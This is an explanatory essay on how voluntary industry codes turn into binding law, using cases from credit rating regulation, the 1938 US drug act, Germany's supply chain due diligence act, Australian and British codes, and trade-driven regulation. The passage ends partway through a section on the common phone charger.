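Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrowers usually pay for the ratings, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. The agencies came under heavy criticism after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, because they had rated its debt as fairly safe until a few days earlier.

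In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published a code of conduct for credit rating agencies. It covered the quality of ratings, conflicts of interest and disclosure, and asked each agency to adopt its own version and explain any departures. In early 2006 the European Commission decided not to legislate because it considered existing EU financial law and the IOSCO code sufficient. It kept the option of legislating if agencies did not comply or a serious market failure occurred, and asked a committee of national securities regulators, known as CESR, to monitor compliance.

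CESR's first report, at the end of 2006, concluded that the agencies largely complied, with some exceptions, including in how they separated ratings from their other services. But CESR had no power to inspect the agencies, and its method was better suited to checking their written policies than the daily work of their analysts. In 2007 the agencies began downgrading large numbers of securities backed by risky American mortgages, including many they had given top grades.

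Official monitors had not found widespread breaches before the crash. Even in May 2008, CESR saw no evidence that regulation would have prevented the faulty mortgage ratings, and it recommended a stronger monitoring body instead. But in June Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, called the IOSCO code toothless and announced that he would propose a law. The Commission published its proposal in November, eight weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the EU adopted Regulation 1060/2009 in September 2009.

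The Regulation drew heavily on the IOSCO code but increased obligation, precision and delegation. The code had asked agencies to keep ratings separate from consulting, for example, whereas the Regulation forbade them to advise the companies they rated. Agencies also had to register and accept supervision. A new EU authority took over this supervision in 2011, with power to seek information and impose fines.

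According to *Institutional Change in the Regulation of Financial Markets*, people soon widely agreed that a failure to regulate international finance was a prominent cause of the financial crisis. A code can lose political support in this way even if its signatories have mostly followed it. For the European Commission in 2008, the credit rating agencies' record of compliance was no longer much of an argument for their code, because the ratings had still been wrong.

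### Which crises lead to law

Both of these codes became law, so they cannot show how often a crisis has that effect. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Recalibrating risk* that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be crises that brought no significant regulatory change. They also give an example of regulation without a preceding crisis, the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990.

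Balleisen and colleagues' chapter concludes *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses the book covers range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. They mostly chose cases in which some change followed, because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis rather than whether it does.

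An earlier presentation from the same project, Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), lists conditions that separate significant change from cosmetic change. Governments do more after a crisis if they have already invested in a reform that opponents blocked. Severe harm with clear villains and victims helps, as does a persuasive account of what went wrong. People must see the crisis as relevant to them, either because it happened nearby or they rely on similar technology and institutions. Repeated crises can build pressure and give officials time to refine their ideas.

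These conditions are plausible, but together they could explain almost any outcome in hindsight. If a disaster produced no law, a historian can usually say that there was no clear villain or that the public felt too remote from it. To test the conditions properly, researchers would have to score each one before the outcome was known.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), one of the few studies to compare many countries, found that neither the frequency nor the severity of natural hazard events was generally associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. The study covered 85 countries over eight years, measured severity by deaths, economic losses and people affected, and controlled for national income, among other things. Because it examined government policy on natural hazards, where there is rarely a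 company to blame, the result may not carry over to industrial scandals.

A mass poisoning in the United States in 1930 suggests that blame can affect whether a disaster changes policy. During Prohibition many people drank a medicine called Jamaica ginger for its alcohol, and a contaminated batch left thousands partly paralysed. An association of victims claimed 30,000 members, according to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*. Two partners in a Boston firm received fines and probation for illegal alcohol distribution and false labelling, but public policy did not change. Neighbours, and even some victims, thought the drinkers had brought it on themselves.

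### The drug law of 1938

Seven years later, a different medicine killed far fewer people, but Congress passed a major drug law within months. S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, had dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It had tested the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label was false, since an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one did not.

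In the familiar account, given in the FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, more than 100 people died and the public outcry propelled a stalled bill through Congress. Carpenter and Sin (2007) use this law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event arouses the public and politicians respond with regulation. They observe that scholars repeat this narrative as a commonplace. The law replaced an older statute rather than a voluntary code, but the question of what a disaster contributes is the same.

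Much of the contemporary evidence does not fit the simple story that the deaths produced the law. Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the original bill in June 1933, more than four years before the deaths. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, wrote soon after the law passed that there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. According to his paper *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the industries aimed to keep the law narrow because defeating it outright might have alienated consumers. The House killed one version in June 1936 in a dispute over which agency should control advertising, but the Senate passed another in March 1937, several months before the poisoning.

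There was also little sign of a public outcry. Cavers found that the *New York Times* had apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that officials and their allies in Congress had shaped how people understood the deaths. According to *Reputation, FDA's Version*, Asterisk's review of the book, the poisoning received limited coverage until a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl.

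The disaster had a clearer effect on the law's content. In 1933 the drafters had kept the FDA in its existing role of detecting violations after products went on sale. Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have protected consumers better but had no chance in Congress. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had reviewed their safety, and the Senate passed it without debate. Congress included a similar provision in the final act.

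The opponents still had considerable power. The act left control of most advertising with another agency, as many firms wanted. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on pesticide residues, persuaded the House to let courts across the country suspend the FDA's regulations. The secretary of agriculture warned that keeping the old law would be better than passing a new one with this provision, and negotiators had to weaken the provision before the bill could pass. The deaths seem to have made one new safeguard easy to enact without settling the older disputes.

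Cavers had worked on the bill and admitted that he was a biased judge. He had reason to credit its supporters' persistence rather than an accident. But the dates of the bills and votes, which do not depend on his opinion, show that Congress was already close to passing a law, though not that it would have passed one in 1938.

### Speeding up a law or causing it

Critics of the tragedy narrative can therefore object that crises mainly speed up laws already in preparation. Researchers cannot answer this objection by checking only whether a law soon follows a crisis. Suppose they follow two otherwise similar groups of 100 voluntary codes, and a disaster affects every code in one group at the start. The table uses invented figures to show how many codes would have become law under each explanation.

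| | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 10 | 40 |
| Disaster that only speeds up laws | 30 | 40 |
| Disaster that causes additional laws | 30 | 60 |

After two years, the disaster has tripled the number of laws under either explanation, but the results differ later. If disasters only speed up laws, few more will pass after the initial rush, because the codes most likely to become law already have. The codes without a disaster will then catch up. If disasters cause laws that would otherwise never have passed, the gap will remain. Balleisen estimates that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, so even ten years may be too short to tell which explanation is right.

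The best evidence of a crisis's effect on a single law comes from documents written before the crisis, such as draft bills, votes and official statements of intent. A drug bill had already passed the Senate before the 1937 poisoning, so the poisoning may have changed little more than the date of the act and some of its contents. By contrast, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the text was ready in the IAEA's guidelines, but these recommended arrangements among neighbours, and a worldwide treaty was not close to adoption. The political decision to make the text binding came after the explosion.

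The EU's rating agency law was even further from passing when the crash came, because the Commission had formally decided against legislation less than three years before proposing it. Still, without the crash, the EU might have passed a law some years later, perhaps a weaker one. The US Congress passed its own Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in September 2006, nearly five years after Enron's bankruptcy and before the mortgage crisis.

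Sometimes a bill's supporters also help to produce the scandal. In 1962 a US bill to strengthen drug regulation was in trouble when the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed the bill within three months. According to Asterisk's account of Carpenter's book, the staff of a Senate subcommittee led by the bill's sponsor, Estes Kefauver, had leaked the story to help it pass. The birth defects were real, but the leak determined when American newspaper readers learned about Kelsey. Researchers who date a scandal from its first headlines may therefore conclude that the headlines set off the campaign for a law when they were part of it.

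## Official monitoring and documented noncompliance

Disasters lead governments to reconsider legislation without warning, but a government can also schedule a review by setting a date to check whether voluntary action has worked. Documented noncompliance is published evidence that signatories or target firms are not following a voluntary code. It works best as a trigger for legislation when there is a stated target, a measurement of what firms do, a published shortfall, and a promise, made before anyone knows the result, to legislate if firms miss the target.

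The promise matters because people can disagree about how to respond to a shortfall. If a survey finds that 40 per cent of firms follow a code, supporters of a law will call that a failure, while opponents will call it a good start and ask for more time. A target set in advance defines failure, and a promise commits the government to a response. Politicians who dislike the idea of a law may accept both because they expect firms to meet the target or because the decision is years away. If firms then miss the target, those politicians can block the law only by breaking their word.

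If the promise ties a law to a survey result, it also gives firms that oppose the law a reason to lobby over the questionnaire. Both effects appeared in Germany, which ran the most elaborate test of this kind.

### Germany's target and its promise

In December 2016 the German cabinet adopted a National Action Plan to carry out the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It asked firms to practise human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm to people in their own operations and supply chains and acting to prevent it. The plan had five core elements: a policy statement, a procedure for identifying harm, measures to prevent it and checks on whether they work, reporting, and a way for people to complain.

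The target was for at least half of all firms based in Germany with more than 500 employees to have adopted these elements by 2020. The Federal Foreign Office's *Final Report of the NAP Monitoring (2018–2020)* (2020) shows how the planned consequences of missing this target became stricter. In the 2016 plan, the government undertook only to consider further action, which might include legislation. In their March 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) wrote that if a review in 2020 found voluntary action insufficient, "we will introduce appropriate legislation at the national level", and that they would press for an EU-wide law.

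That sentence did not define "insufficient", but the target in the 2016 plan was an obvious test. A coalition agreement has no legal force, so no court could have made the government keep the promise. But if the survey showed a shortfall, the SPD, which wanted a law, could use the agreement both parties had signed to put political pressure on its partner.

### How the survey worked

The Foreign Office hired a group of consultancies led by the accounting firm EY. They interviewed 30 companies in 2018 to develop the method, then surveyed random samples in 2019 and 2020. According to CSR in Deutschland's *Monitoring*, a government page, the target group contained about 7,400 firms. In 2020 the consultants invited about 2,200 of them and needed 365 responses for a representative result. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany monitoring of the national action plan on business human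 rights* records that they received 455 valid responses.

Firms described their own practices in an online questionnaire. Under the survey's "comply or explain" rule, a firm that had not taken a step could still pass by giving a good reason. A firm with no significant investments, for example, did not have to include investments in its analysis of human rights risks.

The consultants then checked whether the answers were plausible by comparing them with media reports and typical problems in each firm's industry. They also looked for contradictions and tried to resolve them with firms that had agreed to be contacted. They had planned to interview outsiders as a final stage, but this proved unnecessary. Nobody inspected a factory or audited a firm's procedures, so a company that overstated its practices without contradicting itself could have passed.

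In the 2020 survey, between 12.8 and 16.5 per cent of firms complied. The result is a range because the consultants had four defensible ways of weighting the sample to match the whole group of firms. The 2019 range was 16.7 to 18.6 per cent, but the Foreign Office attributed the difference to better weighting data rather than a real decline.

Participation was voluntary, and about four in five invited firms did not respond. Weighting can correct for visible differences, such as size and sector, but not for hidden ones, such as how seriously managers take human rights. Firms with good practices were probably more willing to respond, so the true rate was probably even lower.

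By a rough calculation, the firms that gave no valid answer are unlikely to have changed the finding that most firms did not comply. If 15 per cent of the 455 respondents complied, that is about 68 firms. For half of the 2,200 invited firms to have complied, about 1,030 of the 1,745 that gave no valid answer would also have had to comply. That is 59 per cent, nearly four times the rate among respondents. If none of them complied, the overall rate was about 3 per cent.

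### Five requirements at once

The Federal Foreign Office's *Monitoring the National Action Plan for Business and Human Rights (NAP)* (2020) counted a firm as compliant only if it had adequately introduced all five elements. The rates for individual elements were much higher.

| Core element | Share of firms that met it in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Policy statement | 38.0–45.3% |
| Procedure for identifying harm | 20.2–24.0% |
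| Measures to prevent harm, and checks on them | 20.8–25.1% |
| Reporting | 59.0–62.8% |
| Complaints procedure | 56.3–58.4% |
| All five | 12.8–16.5% |

The share of firms that meet all five elements cannot exceed the share that meet the hardest one, about 22 per cent. How far it falls below that depends on whether the same firms meet each element. If the five were unrelated, multiplying the midpoints of the ranges would give less than 1 per cent. The actual figure is far higher because good practices cluster in the same firms. The second and third elements are also linked by design, since the preventive measures were supposed to follow from the risk analysis. About half of firms had no such analysis, so they could hardly meet the third element either.

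German business would have missed the 50 per cent target even under more lenient scoring. The strict rule counted a firm with four good procedures and one weak one as a failure, just like a firm that had done nothing, so critics could say it made business look worse than it was. But the average compliance rate across the five procedures was about 41 per cent. The consultants classed another 10 to 12 per cent of firms as "on the right track", and less than 1 per cent as having a credible plan to comply by the end of the year. Adding both groups to the compliers gives at most about 29 per cent. Only reporting and complaints procedures passed 50 per cent on their own, and neither identifies where a company's suppliers are harming people.

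The low rate is also hard to explain if a threat of legislation makes firms comply. The government had announced the threat two years earlier, and in November 2018 five ministers wrote to every firm in the target group about the survey. The number of firms helps to explain why so few responded. Firms could easily free ride because one company out of 7,400 could raise the compliance rate by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the results were anonymous, even to the government, so no firm would be individually embarrassed for doing nothing.

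### The fight over the criteria

The ten ministries on the committee supervising the survey decided by consensus, so the economics ministry, led by the Christian Democrat Peter Altmaier, could delay any decision it opposed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Germany* (2019), the ministry was trying to weaken the monitoring when senior officials met in July 2019 to discuss the method. The disagreement among ministries delayed the first representative survey by about three months.

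On 19 August 2019 Altmaier wrote to the association of German chambers of commerce. Campaigners later obtained the letter through a freedom of information request. According to a blog post from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, he thanked the association for its suggestions and confirmed that they had led to changes in the questions and requirements. EY had first planned to count firms that did not answer, or did not finish, as noncompliant, but the final method left them out.

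*Wirtschaftslobby gegen Menschenrechte* (2020), a briefing by Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, the coalition that campaigned for a law, treats the letter as proof that the ministry and the chancellery had weakened the survey so that firms would do well and no law would follow. The campaigners had an obvious interest in that reading. The final method's treatment of firms that did not respond was also defensible, because failing to return a form is not evidence of failing to protect workers. Still, the letter shows that the organisations facing a possible law had helped to set the test that would decide whether it was introduced.

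The result was more damaging because business had helped to write the test. After the 2019 figures appeared, business associations attacked a method they had earlier called a good compromise. They objected that a firm that departed from the plan had to prove its alternative was equivalent, and that firms with real but incomplete progress received no credit. They also argued that the government should wait until the end of 2020 before judging, and later that companies struggling with the pandemic could not bear new rules. None of these complaints could explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

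### From the survey to the 2021 act

The government received the results in the summer of 2020. The labour minister, Hubertus Heil, and the development minister, Gerd Müller, said that the coalition agreement now applied, and Chancellor Angela Merkel said she supported a law. Müller belonged to the conservative side of the coalition, so the SPD was not alone in pressing for a law.

The promise ensured that there would be a bill but left its contents open, and the argument moved to what the bill should contain. By the time the cabinet approved a draft in early March 2021, the economics ministry had secured weaker terms on most of the important points. Three weeks later, the business wing of the CDU/CSU in parliament called even this version unacceptable. The Bundestag passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act on 11 June 2021, in the second-to-last week of its session, and until the end it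 was unclear whether the bill would pass in time (Boll, *German Supply Chain Act makes corporate responsibility mandatory*).

The act, which took effect in January 2023, scored higher than the plan on obligation and delegation because firms now had legal duties and a federal agency, BAFA, could investigate and fine them. In other respects the act was less demanding. The plan had covered firms with more than 500 employees, while the act eventually applied to those with at least 1,000 in Germany. Under the plan, firms were supposed to examine every relevant stage of their supply chains, but the act normally required them to analyse only their direct suppliers. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz's *Not there yet but finally at the start*, issued on the day of the vote, called the act a "partial success" and criticised it for doing nothing to improve victims' right to compensation.

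In *From voluntary to mandatory corporate accountability*, Weihrauch, Carodenuto and Leipold (2023) studied the politics of the act through policy documents and 21 interviews. They concluded that the monitoring was the decisive strategy because it gave a law legitimacy and created an opening for its supporters. The history fits this view, because a 2012 fire at a Karachi factory that supplied the German retailer KiK killed almost 300 people and started a public debate, but Germany still had no law eight years later.

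The monitoring is harder to separate from the politics that produced it. The coalition made its promise because the SPD already wanted legislation, and the SPD was still in government when the results came in. A government willing to make such a promise is more likely than most to pass a law anyway. But the SPD could not pass one alone, and the survey seems to have mattered most to its coalition partner. That party's economics minister had worked to avoid a bad result, but its chancellor accepted the consequences when one came.

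### How the act weakened

In April 2025, less than three years after the act took effect, the CDU/CSU and SPD, again forming a government together, agreed to abolish it and move to European standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Align, Yes, But Also Enforce* (2025). The EU had adopted its own due diligence directive in 2024, the wider law that the 2018 coalition had promised to seek.

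The government proposed to keep the act's main duties but relax their enforcement until the new rules arrive. The amending bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), would abolish firms' annual reports to BAFA, retroactively from January 2023, and limit fines to the breaches it treats as most serious, such as failing to act on a known human rights risk. Without waiting for parliament, the economics ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only serious violations, and BAFA switched off its online reporting form that November, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026).

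In a joint letter published by the retail federation HDE, *Nationalen Sonderweg beenden* (2026), trade associations complained that the bill would bring no noticeable relief because the duties of care and documentation remained.

Meanwhile the EU narrowed its directive to companies with at least 5,000 employees and annual turnover above €1.5 billion, a change the CDU had lobbied for. In July 2026 the German coalition agreed to copy the narrower version exactly. Van Rinsum (2026) writes in *Reformpaket der Koalition* that this would leave 150 firms covered. About 5,200 had been subject to the reporting duty, including almost 3,000 foreign companies with branches in Germany. The directive has a clause meant to stop governments from using it to weaken existing laws, so the plan may face a legal challenge.

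In August 2026 the act was still in force and the Bundestag had not voted on the amending bill. But according to ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, BAFA's supply chain division had filled 83 of its 101 posts, and only 38 people worked on supply chain control. The act was formally as strong as before on all three dimensions of legalization, but delegation had become much weaker in practice.

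Germany made due diligence compulsory only after years of surveys and a published finding that voluntary compliance had fallen short. It did not require similar evidence to roll the law back. The government justifies the bill by the burden on German firms compared with their European competitors, and it gave associations half a day to comment on the draft. It estimates that ending the reports would save business €4.1 million a year, or about €800 per firm. This would also remove the most regular source of evidence on whether firms obey the act, although they would still have to keep internal records that BAFA could ask to see. A future government would have less evidence with which to argue for tougher rules.

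### Two other reviews

In Australia, an official review led to law without a promise like Germany's. The Food and Grocery Code of Conduct, introduced in 2015, governs how supermarkets treat their suppliers. Signing was voluntary, but the code legally bound any supermarket that signed. The competition regulator could take signatories to court but could not seek financial penalties under the code. The three largest chains, Woolworths, Coles and Aldi, signed, and the wholesaler Metcash joined later.

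The government commissioned two reviews. The first, in 2018, recommended improving the code but keeping it voluntary, and it stayed voluntary. The second, led by the former minister Craig Emerson, reported in June 2024, when food prices were a major political issue. Emerson found that the code was not effective. Suppliers rarely complained, because they depended on a few large customers and feared retaliation. He recommended a mandatory code for supermarkets and wholesalers with annual revenue above A$5 billion, with heavy penalties for breaches. The government accepted his recommendations, and the mandatory code began on 1 April 2025.

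The revenue threshold covered the same four companies that had already signed, so making the code mandatory mattered mainly for the penalties. For the most serious breaches, these can reach A$10 million, three times the benefit gained or 10 per cent of turnover, whichever is greatest. Ministers could replace the existing code with a mandatory one fairly easily because it was already a regulation under competition law, although Parliament had to approve the higher penalties.

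In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which invited companies to choose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Ministers had said that they would consider stronger measures if voluntary ones failed, but they set no level of performance that would count as failure and did not promise to act on a finding that companies had fallen short. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges, objecting that the pledges were not specific or measurable and that the government had not said what it would do if they did not work.

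Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the Deal and published their main findings in 2015. Many of the food and alcohol pledges relied on informing consumers, which tends to change behaviour less than measures such as higher prices. Many companies had promised things they were already doing, and their progress reports often contained too little detail to assess. The Deal faded away after the general election that year.

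Binding rules on some of the same subjects came later. A tax on sugary drinks took effect in 2018, and since April 2022 large restaurants, cafés and takeaways in England have had to show calories on their menus. The calorie rule hardened one of the Deal's voluntary pledges into law, but it came seven years after the evaluation and under different governments, so the evaluation can hardly explain the timing.

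| | German action plan | Australian grocery code | UK Responsibility Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set in advance | Half of large firms by 2020 | None in figures | None |
| Commitment if it failed | Legislation | None comparable | To consider stronger measures |
| Finding | 12.8–16.5% complied (2020) | Code not effective (2024) | Weak pledges, many already under way (2015) |
| What followed | Act passed within a year | Mandatory code within a year | Deal lapsed; a few binding rules years later |

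The Australian case shows that a government can respond to a critical review without a prior promise if it wants to act and has a legal instrument ready. Australia also had only four companies to regulate, and most voters had a direct interest in the subject. A promise probably matters more where the government is divided, as Germany's was. Three cases cannot establish this, and compliance was measured in all three. Many codes have no official evaluation, so nobody knows how many would fail one.

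### What decides whether monitoring bites

One design choice in all such exercises, including the studies that score AI companies on their safety promises, is who measures compliance. Companies in the Responsibility Deal reported their own progress. In Germany, consultants checked what firms told them, but ministries with opposite aims had to agree on the criteria. An evaluator that depends on firms for information, as the European monitors of credit rating agencies did, can detect missing policies more easily than bad conduct.

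Relying on complaints has a different weakness, which Emerson's review exposed. Few complaints may mean that supermarkets treat suppliers well, or that suppliers fear the supermarkets. A confidential survey of suppliers can help show which is true.

A compliance rate can depend heavily on which firms are counted. Suppose ten firms in an industry of twenty sign a code and eight of them keep it. Compliance is 80 per cent among signatories but 40 per cent across the industry. The first figure shows whether signatories keep their promises, while the second is a better guide to how much difference a law might make. An evaluation that covers only signatories, as with the Responsibility Deal, can find high compliance even if half the industry ignores the code. Germany avoided this problem because its plan had no signatories. The government addressed the plan to every large firm and drew its sample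 from all of them.

Vague commitments make it harder for firms to fail an assessment. The German plan described the policy statement in some detail but was much less specific about reporting and complaints procedures. Where the plan gave too little guidance to support a requirement, the consultants set none and did not count firms' answers to the related questions. This may be one reason reporting and complaints had the highest pass rates. A government that wants a meaningful test therefore has to write it into the code at the start, when firms can still refuse to sign.

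Firms can also keep a precise pledge without changing what they do, so researchers studying the Responsibility Deal judged whether each company's action was likely to have begun because of the Deal.

Two deadlines mattered. The first was the plan's target of "by 2020", which could mean the start or the end of the year. Because of this ambiguity, the consultants created a category for firms with plans to comply by December, and business groups could argue for waiting. The second was the end of the government's term. The coalition's promise bound only that coalition, which faced an election in September 2021, and the act passed with about a week left in the parliamentary session. The three-month delay in 2019 could have prevented the act from passing if the consultants had not made up the time. When a target date falls near the end of a parliament, opponents can easily defeat a law by prolonging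 the argument over the figures.

### Does measuring delay the law?

Monitoring takes time, and a government can use it as a reason to do nothing in the meantime. Germany's act took effect six years after its action plan. For the first four of those years, the government could tell anyone who asked for legislation to wait for the survey. Firms have an interest in such a delay even if they expect to fail, much as an impatient firm may sign a code only to postpone a law.

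If the target of 50 per cent compliance had been met, the government could have declared success while some 3,700 large companies were still not doing what it asked. A code can meet its target without changing what the worst offenders do, because firms that cause serious harm are unlikely to be among the first to comply.

The monitoring delayed the German act only if a law would have passed sooner without it. In 2016 the cabinet would adopt only a voluntary plan, and in 2018 the CDU/CSU agreed to a law only if that plan failed. Without a survey, the most likely alternative was probably a voluntary plan with no end date. The objection that monitoring delays legislation applies more strongly to the Responsibility Deal, which ran for four years with no result that would have obliged ministers to act.

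A government can lose less by waiting if it drafts the bill while the survey is under way. Germany's coalition began serious bargaining over the text only after the results came in, which gave business a second chance to weaken it. Agreeing on the text in 2018 would have shortened the delay and let firms know exactly what they faced, but the coalition would have had to settle its hardest disagreement at the start instead of putting it off by promising a survey.

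## Trade and the demand for uniform rules

Trade can turn a voluntary code into law even if its signatories keep their promises and nothing goes wrong. The government of a large market may adopt strict rules that foreign firms then follow everywhere. Trade treaties may make a voluntary standard the benchmark for national rules. Firms that face different local laws may ask for a single national law, although they would prefer no law at all.

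### How large markets export their rules

After California tightened its limits on car emissions, most other American states followed. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) explains it by exporters' incentives. A firm that sells to a large, rich market must meet that market's strict rules. Once it has adapted its products, it gains from a similar law at home, because it can make one version for both markets while domestic rivals have to catch up. It may then lobby for the law alongside environmental or consumer groups.

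The effect occurs only when the large market prefers strict rules, which is common for consumer and environmental protection but less so for finance or telecommunications, where rich countries may export lax rules instead. The savings from a common standard must also exceed the extra cost of meeting it.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU and named it the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) argues that a government can set rules for the world market by itself only if five conditions hold.

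| Condition | Example of its absence |
|---|---|
| Exporters cannot afford to give up the market | American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its vehicle recycling rules barely affected them |
| Regulators have the expertise and power to enforce the rules | Some fast-growing economies have many buyers but inexperienced agencies |
| The government wants strict rules | EU members disagree about corporate tax |
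| The regulated activity cannot move away | Traders could escape a tax on financial transactions by using another financial centre |
| Firms cannot profitably treat each market differently | A company can pay different wages in different countries |

The last condition determines whether a strict rule spreads beyond the market that adopted it. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives several reasons why firms may not divide their markets. Companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another. Separate privacy settings may be technically difficult, separate production lines may be too expensive, and some firms want a single global brand.

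Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which firms follow EU rules worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments enact similar rules. Only the de jure effect turns a norm into hard law outside the EU, and Bradford finds that it often does not occur. If firms already follow a European rule everywhere, a legislature elsewhere will face less resistance to copying it, because exporters have already paid to adapt. But copying the rule will also achieve less, since the country's citizens already enjoy much of the benefit.

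Governments may also copy EU law because its detailed rules, available in many languages, are a convenient template for countries with fewer experts. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, attributes the spread of European-style privacy law partly to governments' fear of losing access to the EU market. It objects that the people affected had no vote on the rules.

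### Voluntary standards in trade law

Two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements that took effect in 1995 give voluntary international standards a legal role. One is the food safety agreement that gave the Codex standards their legal weight. The other, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, covers most other binding rules on products. Under it, a government must use any relevant international standard as a basis for its own rule, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. A rule that follows the standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

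A dispute over sardines shows how this works. A Codex standard let traders sell about twenty species of fish as sardines, as long as labels for all but the European species added a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". An EU regulation reserved the word for the European species, so Peru could not use it for its Pacific fish. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on the Codex standard, even though no government had agreed to be bound by that standard. The EU changed its law the following year.

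The Appellate Body has not made such standards fully binding. In the dispute over hormone-treated beef, it held in 1998 that a national rule can be "based on" a Codex standard without conforming to it in every respect. The EU still lost, because it had no adequate risk assessment to support its stricter ban.

Neither agreement requires a government to regulate, so a country with no law on sardine labels breaches neither. Trade law therefore does little to start legislation, but it gives a government that wants to legislate a ready text and some protection for using it. It also puts more pressure on strict rules than on lax ones, because exporters seldom complain that foreign rules are too lenient.

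Most industry codes do not qualify as international standards, which must come from a body open to all WTO members. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat one agreement's definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna as an international standard because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. A pledge by a few large companies would not qualify either unless an open standards body adopted it. Enforcement has also weakened. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government could then stall a ruling by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

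### When firms ask for a law

Firms that sell in several places may want a binding rule simply because one law can cost less to comply with than several. Suppose a company operates in three states and would prefer no law at all. Each state is considering its own law, which would cost the company 4 to comply with. Because the laws differ, the costs add up, reaching 12 if all three pass. A national law that replaced them would cost 9, or 5 if the company could get a weaker version. The table shows which national law the company would support.

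| State laws in force | Cost of state laws | National law costing 9 | National law costing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Oppose | Oppose |
| One | 4 | Oppose | Oppose |
| Two | 8 | Oppose | Support |
| Three | 12 | Support | Support |

The company switches sides even though its view of regulation hasn't changed, and it may switch before the third state acts. With two state laws in force, it will support the stricter national law once the chance of a third exceeds one in four. At that chance, the expected cost of the state laws is 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 9, which equals the cost of the national law.

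The result depends on preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. If the state laws stayed in force, the national law would raise the total cost to 21. A firm that sells in only one state would oppose the national law even with preemption, since it would pay 9 instead of 4. Large firms are therefore more likely than small local ones to ask for uniform rules.

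Whether a company wants a national law also depends on how the state laws differ. If one product could satisfy all three laws at a cost of 6, the company would sell it everywhere and would not need a national law costing 9. Firms respond this way in the California effect. They have more reason to ask for a national law when the local rules conflict and no single product can meet them all.

US makers of cleaning products treated a California law on ingredient disclosure as if it were a national standard, and prepared to label all their American products accordingly (Brannon and Kemp, 2021). New York then introduced its own disclosure programme with different requirements, and trade associations successfully challenged it in court.

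Food manufacturers turned to Congress after Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food from July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same. Manufacturers first backed a federal bill that would have blocked the state laws and left labelling voluntary. The House of Representatives passed it in 2015, but a similar bill stalled in the Senate in March 2016. The industry's main trade association then supported a compromise bill that made disclosure compulsory nationwide, which became law four weeks after Vermont's rules took effect.

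The compromise was weaker than Vermont's law in other respects. Companies could replace the words on the packet with a code for shoppers to scan, and the federal act set no fines, while Vermont could fine a company $1,000 a day for each product. Manufacturers preferred a uniform voluntary system, then a weak national law, and lastly a patchwork of state laws. Only one state law had taken effect by then, so they were reacting largely to laws they expected. The fight over whether US federal law should preempt state AI laws involves the same calculation.

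Bradford observes that in Europe, too, even businesses that would like laxer rules prefer one strict EU standard to conflicting national ones. One route to hard law can also lead to another. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of Vogel's later research, progressive US states copied European product rules, which fragmented the American market. Such fragmentation gives firms a reason to seek a federal law. Researchers have mostly studied the laws that passed, so how often firms' requests succeed is unknown.

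### The common charger

Before 2009 Europe had more than 30 types of mobile phone charger, according to RPA's *Common charger 2.0* (2019), a study for the industry. In June 2009, at the European Commission's request, the major manufacturers signed a memorandum of understanding in which they agreed to make phones that could charge through a common connector, micro-USB. A firm could keep its own connector if it offered an adaptor.

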